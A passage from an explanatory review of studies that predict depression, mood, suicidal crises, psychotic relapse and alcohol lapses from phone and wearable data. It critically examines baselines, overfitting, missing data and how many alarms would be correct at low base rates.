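Each type of model beat the baseline in eight of the eleven patients, though not the same eight. This is better evidence than the 2024 study provides that personal models can improve on simply predicting a patient's average. But the gains were mostly tiny, exceeding half a point on the 20-point scale for only two patients. The researchers had planned to analyse further only patients whose models explained at least 30% of the variance with an average error below one point. No patient met both conditions, so they settled for any reliable improvement over the baseline.

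Some of the improvement may have come from calendar features rather than the sensors. The models also received the day of the week, the month and the time since the study began, and the linear models relied partly on these features. If a patient recovers steadily, a model can beat a constant guess using the date alone. The study did not compare its models with one that used only the calendar features.

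The baseline was also a weaker guess than yesterday's score for a patient whose symptoms shift to a new level. Suppose a patient averages 12 during training and then scores between 5 and 7 for the next month. The old average is off by about 6 points a day, and a model that improves on it by 1.23 is still off by nearly 5. Yesterday's score would be off by at most 2. Patient I, who had the largest gain, also had a baseline that fitted the later months very badly. An app meant to replace daily questionnaires would not have yesterday's score, so an average is a reasonable comparison for that use. But the app would still have the patient's last answers from the training period, and MONDY did not test a guess based on those either.

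### How much comes from past scores

*Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how much worse a model predicts without a person's earlier score. Clinicians rated depression in 95 South Korean adults at the start and end of two weeks. A random forest then used phone data, age, sex and the starting score to predict whether each person's score had risen, fallen or stayed the same. It was right 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.74, when tested on people whose outcomes it had not been trained on.

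Without the starting score, accuracy fell to 47% and the AUC to 0.57. Always predicting "unchanged" would have been just as accurate, because 47% of the participants' scores had not changed. The starting score helps prediction partly because someone who starts at zero cannot improve, and someone who starts unusually high is likely to score lower next time even if nothing has happened. Participants' starting scores averaged only 2.5 points, well within the range that counts as no depression, so the study provides little evidence about patients with severe symptoms.

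Feng and colleagues' data show a similar dependence on a person's usual state. They gave their models each student's ID number, which contains no information about behaviour, and called this personalisation. Without the ID, the neural network's accuracy fell from 67% to 55%, the same as always answering "normal". A random forest identified 36% of the severe weeks with the ID and none without it. With the ID, 95% of its severe predictions were correct. Feng and colleagues suggest that the ID helps models detect departures from a student's normal behaviour. But a model could also use the ID just to learn which students usually have severe symptoms, and the researchers did not test the ID without sensor data.

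In *From Detection to Forecasting*, Gala, Sprigler and colleagues used the same College Experience Study and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about personalisation. When they predicted the next week's category for 121 students, models trained on many students did slightly better than personal ones.

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a series of decision trees) | Other students | 77.7% |
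| Transformer (a neural network for sequences) | Other students | 75.3% |
| The same transformer, adjusted to the student being tested | Other students, then the student's own data | 75.2% |
| Transformer | The student's own data only | 74.4% |
| Markov model (how often one sequence of answers leads to another) | The student's own past answers only | 70.8% |

The transformer's accuracy hardly depended on whose data it was trained on. Adjusting simpler models to individual students made them less accurate, with linear regression falling from 77.2% to 73.2%. However, the researchers also changed the training procedure, which may have caused some of the drop.

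XGBoost and the other simple models were trained on other students, but to make a prediction they received the tested student's last four survey scores along with the phone data, so their inputs included that student's recent level. Feng's models had no past scores as inputs and had to learn each student's level through the ID. Both results are therefore compatible with the idea that a person's past scores account for most of the predictive accuracy. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* similarly found that guessing each person's average predicted moment-to-moment mood about as well as the best models did.

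Gala and colleagues did not report how well simply predicting no change would have performed, or how their best model performed without phone data. About 63% of the surveys were in the normal category. The personal models were much more accurate for students whose scores varied less, who have the least need for a forecast. The correlations between accuracy and variability were −0.85 to −0.89. Even XGBoost found only 32% of severe weeks.

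Balliu and colleagues found that participants whose depression varied more were harder to predict, but that phone features also improved most on the baseline for these participants. This is some evidence in favour of the sensors, but the baseline was so weak that the comparison needs to be repeated using each person's average and last score as baselines.

### When a feature changes its meaning

A personal model can also go out of date, a problem known as drift. If Ana's model has learned that more time at home means worse symptoms, and she then takes a job that lets her work from home, it will wrongly predict a relapse. A drug that makes her sleep longer while her mood improves could also cause errors.

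A whole group's behaviour can shift with the season. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text*, students took about 11,450 steps a day in the first week and 10,780 in week 33. A model trained in the first few weeks might classify that ordinary decline as withdrawal. In Balliu's study, predictions were less accurate for people whose typical depression score differed more between the training and test periods. Many participants were receiving treatment, and those who had started with severe symptoms tended to improve.

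Retraining the model on recent data helps only if the patient keeps answering questionnaires, which passive sensing was supposed to make unnecessary. A month of recent data may also be too little to learn from, while a year of data includes habits the person no longer has. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* found that the variance explained by personal models depended on how the researchers divided the data for testing, which suggests that such models may overfit when each person supplies few observations.

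### Data that go missing because someone is unwell

People may stop charging a watch or answering questions when they feel worst. Statisticians call the resulting gaps in the data informative, because whether a value is missing is related to what it would have been. Software often fills these gaps with typical values, which can make a patient's worst week look ordinary.

In MONDY, the features that recorded such gaps, for example several days in a row without heart data, contributed noticeably to the linear models of four patients. But the researchers had to leave out every day without an evening rating, because they had nothing to compare the prediction with. If patients skipped the rating on their worst days, those days were missing from both the training and the evaluation of the models. The researchers also excluded four of the original 15 patients because they had fewer than 90 days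 of valid ratings.

Balliu and colleagues received only 4,507 of the 11,218 depression tests they expected. More than a third of the people receiving online support in the second wave of the study stopped taking the tests within two weeks. Those in clinical care had more severe symptoms but took the tests more reliably, probably because staff reminded them at their appointments. The researchers argue that missing phone data also depended mainly on such reminders. To fill the gaps, they assumed that the missing values could be estimated from the recorded ones, an assumption they say is hard to test.

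Gaps can also arise for reasons unrelated to health. Kim and colleagues excluded 63 of their 158 participants, 52 of them for not giving the app permission to record which other apps they used. Gala and colleagues kept only students with at least 160 weekly records, or about three years of surveys. Their accuracy figures therefore describe unusually persistent participants, and a student who stops responding during a depressive episode is less likely to be included.

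## Mood from hour to hour and day to day

Depressive illness usually develops over weeks or months, but mood can change within hours, so researchers who study mood can collect far more labels from each person. Someone who rates their mood four times a day gives more answers in a week than the median student in Balliu's study gave in up to 40 weeks. But most of those answers are close to the person's usual mood, and a model is useful only if it can predict the ones that aren't.

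### MoodScope

In *MoodScope*, LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues (2013) tried to use the phone itself as a mood sensor. They recruited 32 iPhone users aged 18 to 29, of whom 25 lived in Beijing and seven attended an American university. In a discussion before the study, all but one of the Beijing participants said they used different apps or contacted different people depending on their mood.

The researchers asked participants to rate their mood at least four times a day for two months on two five-point scales, one for pleasure and one for activeness. Psychologists use these two dimensions to describe moods in the circumplex model. Tense, for example, is active and unpleasant, while calm is inactive and pleasant. The researchers averaged each day's ratings to get the label for that day.

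Meanwhile, software logged calls, texts, emails, app use, websites and location. The researchers computed 128 features for each day. Most were proportions, such as the fraction of calls over the past three days that went to each of the person's ten most frequent contacts. Four features were the person's average pleasure and activeness for each of the two previous days, so the models also used some of the person's earlier answers.

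The researchers fitted a separate linear regression for each participant. A search procedure added features one at a time, each time adding the one that reduced the error most, until no further feature helped. The models used 16 features on average. To test them, the researchers fitted each model on 59 of a person's 60 days and predicted the remaining day, repeating this for every day. A prediction counted as correct if it was within half a point of the day's average.

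| Prediction | Pleasure within half a point | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model | 93% | 0.075 |
| The person's average | 73% | 0.242 |
| Regression on the previous two days' moods | 70% | 0.258 |
| Model trained on other people | 66% | 0.296 |
| The last mood entered | 61% | 0.354 |

The results for activeness were almost the same. Unlike most studies in DeMasi's review, LiKamWa and colleagues compared their models with guesses based on each person's own data, and the personal models were more accurate by 20 percentage points. The model trained on other people's data was less accurate than guessing the person's average.

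Personal models also needed a long training period. After ten days of ratings, they were right only 40% of the time. A hybrid model, which started from other people's data and gave extra weight to the user's own, was right 72% of the time at that point. Always guessing the person's average mood, based on two months of ratings, was about as accurate.

### The repeat in Amsterdam

Three years later, *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016) repeated the approach with Dutch students. Of the 33 who started, 27 supplied enough data. They were 21 years old on average, and 22 were women. For six weeks, an app prompted them five times a day to rate their pleasure and arousal (MoodScope's "activeness") on five-point scales and their overall mood from 1 to 10.

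A second app logged calls, texts, screen time, app use, photos and movement but, unlike MoodScope, not emails, web history or location. The researchers again built a regression for each person by adding features one at a time, but allowed at most eight. They tried choosing features by the error on held-out days and by a standard formula that penalises extra features. A prediction again counted as correct if it was within half a point of the day's average.

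| Prediction | Pleasure | Arousal | Mood from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal model, features chosen by held-out error | 76% | 54% | 57% |
| Personal model, features chosen by formula | 76% | 55% | 55% |
| The person's average | 85% | 63% | 62% |
| Regression on the previous two days' moods | 83% | 63% | 64% |

Both kinds of personal model did worse than both guesses on every scale. Their squared error was also higher, at 0.58 to 0.67 for overall mood compared with 0.41 for guessing the person's average.

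Asselbergs and colleagues also trained each model on all the days so far and tested it on the next one. For overall mood, the personal models started about 15 to 19 percentage points behind predicting the average of past answers, and gained roughly half a point a day. More training might have closed the gap, but only three of the twelve trends tested were statistically reliable. They also doubted that many people would keep rating their mood for 60 days without being paid. They advised against using such models in clinics and concluded that, for similar groups over a similar period, predicting the average of past answers would be enough.

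### A week in a mood diary

Predicting a person's average mood every day scores well because most days are ordinary. In MoodScope, participants chose "neutral" or "pleased" for 78% of their pleasure ratings and one of the two unpleasant options for only 10%. Averaging a day's ratings removes more of the variation, including hour-to-hour changes. Some participants had complained that the app was too slow to capture those changes.

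Suppose Ana averaged 3.8 on the five-point scale over earlier weeks and scored 3.7 last Sunday. This week she has one bad day. The table also includes a hypothetical phone-based model that detects the bad day.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mood | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | |
| Her usual mood | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6 of 7 |
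| Yesterday's mood | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5 of 7 |
| Phone model | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1 of 7 |

Guessing her usual mood is right on 86% of days but misses the bad Friday, the only day when she might have wanted help. Guessing yesterday's mood does worse because a single bad day causes two errors, one when her mood drops and another when it recovers. The phone model identifies the bad Friday but is off by 0.6 points on each of the other days, so it is right on 14% of days. Its squared error, a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, is slightly lower than that of guessing her usual mood, at 0.31 compared with 0.39.

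The half-point rule can therefore make a useful model look bad, but it doesn't explain the Dutch result, since those models also had a higher squared error than guessing the average. The Dutch students' pleasure ratings varied less than those in MoodScope, which left less for a model to predict. Guessing the average gave a squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.24 in MoodScope. But their arousal ratings varied more, with a squared error of 0.34 compared with 0.23, and the personal models did worse than guessing the average on those too.

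### How the search could have produced the 93%

Asselbergs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the studies. They had 42 days of data per person instead of 60, a Dutch sample instead of a mostly Chinese one, and no emails, web history or location. They also excluded four applicants with severe depressive symptoms, whose moods might have varied more. They doubt that the missing data streams mattered much and attribute the difference mainly to the stepwise search, which tends to overfit when there are more candidate features than days.

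The two papers' methods suggest a more specific explanation. MoodScope's search stopped when adding any remaining feature would increase the error. In ordinary regression, an extra feature can never increase the error on the days used for fitting, so the search almost certainly used the error on the held-out days, which the researchers then reported. A search that starts from the person's average and keeps only features that reduce this error cannot end with a larger error than the average, even if the features are meaningless.

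If all 128 features were independent random numbers, the best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.35 with mood over 60 days by luck alone. The search would then add a second feature that happened to fit what the first had missed, and could add a dozen more the same way.

The Amsterdam researchers scored each prediction with a model trained on the person's other days. Their models predicted less accurately than the average did. The version that minimised held-out error could not have done worse than the average if its search had already used the test days. At least part of MoodScope's 20-point lead probably came from how it was tested, but it is unclear how much, because the two studies also differed in their participants and data.

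### What a pulse reveals about a feeling

Phone logs record behaviour, while a watch also records the body. LiKamWa and colleagues describe signals such as heart rate, breathing and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) as "difficult-to-fake" indications of how people feel, but did not use them because they required extra hardware. These signals can still be ambiguous. A person's heart speeds up during an argument, before a first date, after a winning goal and on the way up a flight of stairs. On the circumplex map, a fast pulse is better evidence of how active someone is than of whether they feel good or bad.

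In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, "anger" is a name for many different episodes. The body prepares for whatever the person is about to do, which could be to shout, walk out or sit still through a meeting, and the brain interprets the bodily state using the situation and past experience. If she is right, even much better sensors couldn't tell fear from anger using bodily measurements alone. On the traditional view, each basic emotion has its own bodily signature, so a good enough instrument could tell them apart.

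*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Siegel, Sands, Barrett and others, pooled 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced emotions and measured heart rate, sweating and similar responses. Emotions changed many of these measures, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal between studies of the same emotion.

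Other researchers reply that usable patterns exist if one combines several signals and defines the emotions narrowly enough. Sylvia Kreibig's 2010 review of 134 publications, *Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Emotion*, reported considerable specificity in bodily responses to different emotions once she separated subtypes, such as sadness with and without crying. In *Multivariate Pattern Classification Reveals Autonomic and Experiential Representations of Discrete Emotions*, Kragel and LaBar (2013) used film and music clips to induce states including fear, anger, sadness and amusement. A classifier that combined signals from the heart, skin, breathing and stomach identified the state correctly 58% of the time, well above chance. With the participants' own ratings, it was right 88% of the time.

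These findings can both be true. A fixed signature would have to recur in other people and situations, but a classifier may separate fear from anger within one experiment without finding such a pattern. The dispute is therefore about transfer, which was also the issue for the depression detectors in GLOBEM. Barrett's argument is the stronger one when the goal is a general emotion detector, especially a wrist device that moves all day and cannot measure stomach activity. A personal model has an easier task, because it only has to learn what a fast pulse usually means for Ana on a weekday evening. But it can learn that only from Ana's own reports, and it will be wrong when her evenings change.

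Slower bodily patterns may be easier to interpret. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (Wang, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) used a week of watch and phone data to classify young adults' days as high or low in negative feelings. During training, a language model compared each week with the person's previous 28 days and rated how abnormal five things looked, including sleep, activity and heart signals. A smaller network learned to reproduce these ratings while predicting the mood label. After training, it ran without the language model. Sleep differed most clearly between the high and low groups.

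The network's F1 score was 0.756. F1 combines the share of bad-day predictions that are correct with the share of bad days found, and it depends on how common bad days are. A model that labeled every day bad would score 0.67 if half the days were bad and 0.75 if 60% were.

### Half-hourly moods in six countries

*Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) examines mood on a much shorter timescale. The researchers used DiversityOne, a dataset in which students in eight countries received a mood question about every 30 minutes for four weeks. They excluded two countries with missing or corrupted data and cleaned the rest, which left 54,717 mood reports from 167 students in China, Denmark, India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom.

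For each report, they computed features from the ten minutes around it, such as the share of time spent walking or the number of Bluetooth devices nearby. Half of that window came after the report, so the task was to recognise a mood rather than forecast one. They grouped the answers into positive, neutral and negative.

Their method, FedFAP, uses federated learning. Each country trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's updates, so the students' records never leave the country. FedFAP also lets each country keep features from sensors that others lack, and adapts part of the model to local habits. The researchers expected this to help because the same step count can mean different things in cities with different transport and weather. FedFAP reached an AUC of 0.744 and did better than models trained on the pooled data.

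That AUC is far above GLOBEM's results on unseen datasets, but the tasks are different. FedFAP trains on data from every country in which it makes predictions. Reports half an hour apart also tend to be similar, so how to interpret the score depends on whether the same students are in both the training and test data. With only 17 students in Denmark and 19 each in India and Mexico, a model adapted to a country may also be learning the habits of a few individuals.

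Bad moods were rare everywhere. Of the 11,523 Chinese reports, fewer than about 300, or at most 3%, were negative. Suppose an app were set to catch 24 of the 30 bad moods in 1,000 such reports. If the AUC of 0.744 applied to telling bad moods from all others, and scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the app would also raise about 450 false alarms, and about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

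### A language model that investigates

All the models so far receive the same features for every person and moment. *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) instead let a language model choose which data to look at. The data came from 50 cancer survivors who had together completed 4,112 phone surveys that included a short diary entry. For each survey, the model had to predict whether the person reported wanting to change how they were feeling and whether they reported being available to use some form of support.

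PULSE gives a language model eight tools for querying the phone's records. The model can request one type of data from a chosen period, compare it with the person's usual behaviour, and look up earlier cases with known answers. For example, it might check whether late-night phone use is normal for this person before treating it as a warning sign. Ordinary code does the counting and averaging, because language models make mistakes with tables of numbers. The model makes its prediction after several rounds of queries. The researchers compared this method with a simpler version in which a model read a fixed summary once.

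They tested both versions with and without the diary entry written at the time of the survey. The table shows the investigating version's balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Answer to predict | Phone data without the current diary | Phone data and the current diary |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to change how they feel | 65.1% | 74.3% |
| Is available for support | 71.3% | 72.2% |

The diary raised accuracy by nine percentage points for the first question and by only one for the second. This difference makes sense because phone use and movement can show that someone is busy or travelling, but people usually have to say that they want to feel different.

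Only the investigating version of the system could retrieve extra history and past cases. Wang, Nepal and colleagues therefore present the comparison as one between whole systems, and it can't isolate the effect of choosing what to inspect. Every test also came from a moment when the person had answered the survey. The researchers built PULSE because people may not answer when they most need support, and they say its accuracy at those moments still needs testing.

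### What typed words add

A diary entry has an advantage over ordinary typing because the person writes it for the study while reporting their mood. Words written on request can also help to predict later changes. Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, asked people to write about the past two weeks and measured their symptoms then and three weeks later. The emotional tone of the writing predicted the change in symptoms even after accounting for current symptoms and current mood. This is a stricter test than most sensor studies apply, since a person's starting score often provides much of the accuracy. AI ratings of the tone were as useful as human ratings. But each participant had to write an essay, so the study did not use passive sensing.

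The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents* describes a pilot that followed 38 teenagers through three months of therapy. GPT-4o rated the text entries they were asked to write each day. Only 13 of them also supplied movement data from their phones, which is too few to determine whether text or movement is more informative to a therapist.

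Keyboard apps can also collect text passively. *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood*, a study of adolescents, used one that recorded what participants typed in any app, including messages, social media posts and web searches, but not the replies they received. At noon each day, the app asked them to rate how they had been feeling over the past day from 0 to 100. Matching that rating to the previous day's typing would estimate past mood, whereas a forecast has to use typing from before the period the rating covers.

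According to *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), a September announcement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, Columbia researchers used large language models to analyse text from teenagers' phones, and the models predicted the emergence of depressed moods within days better than older algorithms did. Typed text could support a forecast over that period because a teenager may mention a break-up or an approaching exam before it affects their sleep or movement. But outperforming older algorithms is less impressive than it sounds if those algorithms are less accurate than simply predicting the teenager's usual mood, as the personal models in Amsterdam were.

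Text that merely appears on the screen seems less informative. Džubur and Pejović built an app that logged it for two weeks and collected more than 650,000 entries from 12 people, along with 787 reports of how they felt. Language models had limited success in predicting pleasure or arousal from these entries, even though there were over 800 per mood report on average. Much of what a screen displays comes from other people, adverts and menus, so the few lines that reflect the owner's feelings are hard to pick out.

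The Columbia team is developing an app that would use its predictions to nudge teenagers at risk towards more positive patterns of thought. An accurate forecast would help only if the nudge worked. Wang, Nepal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of support timed this way, which found small average benefits for mental health and large differences between studies.

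## Suicidal crises and relapses

Suicide attempts and psychotic relapses are far more serious than a brief low mood, and much rarer. In the GLOBEM datasets, 36% to 50% of students had at least mild depressive symptoms, so even a small study had many positive cases. If 0.5% of a group has a suicidal crisis in a given month, researchers would have to follow about 1,700 people for a year to record 100 crises for training a model.

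### How many alarms are correct

Whoever receives an alarm needs to know its positive predictive value, the chance that it is correct. This depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of crises it catches), its specificity (the share of non-crises it clears) and the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

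The numerator is the share of the group that receives a correct alarm, and the denominator is the share that receives any alarm. Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have a crisis and 10% of those who don't. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, its AUC is 0.93, higher than any reported below. Among 10,000 people with a base rate of 0.5% a month, 50 have a crisis in a given month, and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 995 of the 9,950 who don't have one, so 40 of its 1,035 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 26.

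The table applies the same model to other base rates.

| Base rate in the period predicted | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.017% (0.5% a month, predicted day by day) | 0.13%, or 1 in 750 |
| 0.5% | 3.9%, or 1 in 26 |
| 2% | 14%, or 1 in 7 |
| 5% | 30%, or 3 in 10 |
| 11% | 50%, or 1 in 2 |
| 20% | 67%, or 2 in 3 |

Clinicians would like to predict the day of a crisis, but narrowing the window from a month to a day cuts the base rate thirtyfold. A model that wrongly flags 10% of days without a crisis would raise about three false alarms per person per month.

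A larger share of alarms is correct when the people monitored are at high risk. *Deep phenotyping of suicidal ideation after discharge from psychiatric inpatient care* notes that suicide risk is elevated immediately after patients leave a psychiatric hospital. If 5% of these patients had a crisis within a month, three in ten alarms would be correct. Relapses can also be common enough to raise the share of correct alarms. In *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis*, 8.2% of 256 people relapsed within four months, or about 2% a month, which would make one in seven alarms correct.

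These figures assume that the model works equally well in every group. Recently discharged patients who are not in crisis may still sleep badly and stay at home, which would make them harder to distinguish from patients who are in crisis. If specificity fell from 90% to 80%, the share of alarms that are correct at a 5% base rate would drop from 30% to 17%.

### Suicidal thoughts

*A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* (Büscher, Winkler and colleagues, 2024) found eleven studies that related passive data to suicidal thoughts or behaviour, with 25 to 2,881 participants each. Most measured phone use, sleep or physical activity, and some also measured heart rate or sweating. Ten studies measured the outcome with questionnaires or clinical rating scales, often with a single question, and some of these scales combined thoughts and behaviour into one score.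 Only one study used health records of suicide attempts and emergency visits.

Four studies tested whether passive data improved on what people reported about themselves. Three found no improvement, as these AUCs show.

| Participants | Passive data alone | Self-report alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 young adults seen in emergency departments | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2,881 first-year medical residents | Not given | 0.735 | 0.739 |
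| 2,459 residents from a later year | Not given | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The fourth study measured skin conductance in 25 suicidal inpatients. Adding the skin conductance data to the patients' reported feelings improved most models of how severe their suicidal thoughts were, but worsened most models of whether they had any.

Self-report has an advantage in these comparisons because the label is also self-reported. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both the mood question and the suicide question. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* makes this point about earlier studies. The overlap could inflate the 0.84 for self-report, but it can't explain why passive data alone reached only 0.56.

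Newer reviews have found much the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, searched for studies up to the end of 2025 and found 14, six of which built predictive models. The AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.89, and the highest came from a single study of heart rate variability. The review did not assess the studies' quality. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* reports AUCs of 0.71 to 0.89 for models built mainly on people's repeated self-reports.

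The screenshot study tested much richer passive data. For 28 days, an app captured the screen every five seconds while the phone was in use, and up to six times a day participants answered two questions about wanting to die. All 70 adults in the analysis had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the month before the study. The researchers trained image-interpreting models on the screenshots from the two hours before each answer to predict whether the person would report any suicidal thoughts.

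The best model had an AUC of 0.83 when it was trained on the first 70% of each person's answers and tested on the rest, but only about 0.50 on new people. When the researchers replaced each prediction with that person's average prediction, the AUC in the first test rose to 0.86, so most of the model's success came from identifying which people often had suicidal thoughts. The model could also distinguish a person's worse moments from their better ones to some extent, with a median AUC of 0.70 among the 39 people for whom it could be calculated, but only after about three weeks of that person's answers.

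### From thoughts to attempts

Participants in the screenshot study reported suicidal thoughts in about a third of their answers, but none attempted suicide during the study. Most suicidal thoughts do not lead to an attempt, so a model that detects them perfectly would still raise many false alarms about attempts. According to Büscher and colleagues, suicidal thoughts often begin years before an attempt, while people take the final steps, including the decision itself, within days to minutes. A forecast made a week ahead therefore cannot reflect a decision the person has not yet made.

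*Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* (Auerbach, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) examined suicidal thoughts and suicidal events separately in 186 adolescents with psychiatric disorders over six months. More than a quarter of them had attempted suicide in the previous year. Twenty participants had 33 suicidal events, including emergency visits, hospital stays and attempts that they or someone else had stopped. Only eight events were actual attempts, or about 0.7 per 100 participants per month. Even in this high-risk group, attempts were nearly as rare as the crises in the 0.5% example.

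When participants spent one standard deviation more time at home than usual, their odds of a suicidal event the following week doubled. The 95% interval was wide, from 1.15 to 3.45 times the usual odds. The researchers then trained models on each participant's first three months and tested them on the next three. The model that used only time at home had an AUC of 0.64, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.78. None of the four other models, which used more location features, background information or both, reliably beat chance.

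Suicidal events occurred about 0.7 times per 100 weeks. If a model's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in weeks with and without events, a model with an AUC of 0.64 that caught 80% of events would also raise an alarm in 63% of uneventful weeks. About 1 in 114 alarms would be correct, compared with 1 in 144 for weeks picked at random.

Time at home did not predict suicidal thoughts in the following week. This suggests that thoughts and events may need different models, although with so few events the difference could be due to chance. The study also shows why researchers want passive data, since participants answered the weekly survey in only 41% of weeks, while their phones supplied location data on about three quarters of days.

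The study in Büscher's review that used health records had a better result, with an AUC of 0.78 for predicting suicide attempts or psychiatric emergency visits within a week. It followed 225 outpatients with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. However, Büscher and colleagues do not list it among the three studies that tested their models on held-out data.

### Relapse in schizophrenia

A psychotic relapse is a return or sharp worsening of symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring in psychosis* covers 203 studies, only two of which included models to predict relapse within the following week.

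Because relapses are rare, several groups have used anomaly detection, which learns a person's normal routine and flags departures from it. The method needs no examples of relapse for training. However, it can also flag harmless changes in routine, such as a holiday, a new job or an exam week.

*Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D'Mello and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 healthy people. The study tracked movement, calls and texts, screen time, sleep, survey answers and performance on a short cognitive game. The system issued a warning when two of these six areas departed from the person's baseline on the same day. The paper reports 89% sensitivity and 75% specificity, with 60% of warnings correct.

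Those percentages are of people rather than days, and they imply that about 27 of the 90 participants relapsed. If 2% of people relapsed each month, only 1 warning in 15 would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Participants also stayed in the study for different lengths of time, from three to twelve months. Those who stayed longer had more time both to relapse and to have an unusual day, so the two could be correlated across participants even if unusual days did not predict relapse.

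Paired anomalies were common in healthy people too, occurring in 11 of the 27 healthy participants, many of them students with irregular schedules, and in 28 of the 63 patients. Most of the false warnings came from the healthy group, though, and roughly 24 of the 28 patients with a warning did relapse. But the definition of relapse was broad. Nobody went into hospital, and for most relapses the patient's own clinician or medical record noted worse symptoms or a need for more care.

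Researchers from the same group then tried anomaly detection in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* (Cohen, Naslund and colleagues, 2023) followed 76 patients and 56 healthy people for about five months on average. Twenty patients relapsed, three of them twice. Of the software's 188 alarms, 13 (6.9%) were correct. Sensitivity was 0.6% and specificity 99.7%.

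The 0.6% understates how many relapses the alarms could have warned of. The totals imply that the researchers scored about three tests per participant per day, or some 90 in the month before a relapse, and a single alarm among them could have warned a clinician. Still, the 13 correct alarms could have warned of at most 13 of the 23 relapses. The software raised about one alarm per participant every 110 days. Random alarms would have been correct about 3.4% of the time, and anomaly detection roughly doubled that share. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the method is viable, but an alarm that is wrong 93% of the time would be a poor reason to change a patient's medication.

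More elaborate models have not solved the problem. *Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (Tsalkitzis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight patients, each of whom had at least one relapse. One of its models learned from about 200 relapse-free days per patient to predict heart signals five minutes ahead. Five small networks each made the prediction, and unusually strong disagreement between them counted as a sign of relapse. The paper reports an 8% improvement over the winner of an earlier competition on the average of two measures, but the best AUC on the test days was 0.516, barely above guessing.

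### Drinking after a period of abstinence

Lapses in recovery from alcohol use disorder are easier to predict because they are frequent. A lapse is any drinking by someone trying to abstain. *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery* (Wyant, Yu and Curtin, 2026) followed 144 people in Wisconsin who had stopped drinking one to eight weeks before joining. Participants reported any drinking in four surveys a day for up to three months, and they lapsed on 7.5% of days.

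The passive data were call and text logs, without message content. To help interpret the logs, the researchers asked participants about each regular contact, including whether that person drank and whether they supported the participant's recovery. They tested their models on people held out from training. Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, analysed 151 people recruited for the same project, but used the four daily surveys as the main input.

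| Information given to the model | AUC for a lapse within a 24-hour period |
|---|---|
| Call and text logs, with details of contacts | 0.59 |
| Questionnaires completed at the start | 0.69 |
| Logs and starting questionnaires | 0.67 |
| Four surveys a day | 0.89 for the next day, 0.85 two weeks ahead |

The useful signal therefore came from asking participants questions. Even the logs were useful partly because of their answers. Contact with drinkers raised the predicted risk and contact with non-drinkers lowered it, but participants had to report which of their contacts drank. The final model kept no features based on the total number or length of calls.

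If each model were set to catch 80% of lapses and its scores followed the distribution usually assumed, about 26% of the survey model's next-day alarms would be correct, compared with 8.5% of the log model's and 7.5% of alarms raised on random days.

The survey model's AUC may somewhat overstate how well it predicts lapses. Past drinking was among its most important inputs, so part of its performance could come from identifying who lapses often. The researchers also excluded lapse-free periods within 24 hours of a drinking episode, which are probably the hardest to classify. Neither factor seems enough to explain the whole gap between 0.59 and 0.89.

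Passive data may predict drinking better in people who aren't trying to stop. People who are not in treatment have less reason to delete messages about drinking plans, as Wyant and colleagues suspect some of their participants did. *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)* describes a model that predicted binge drinking from phone sensors with about 95% accuracy, but if binges occur in one period in twenty, always predicting "no binge" would be just as accurate.

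### Acting on a weak alarm

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap and harmless. Let B be the benefit of responding to a real crisis and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. On average, responding is worthwhile if

positive predictive value × B > (1 − positive predictive value) × C

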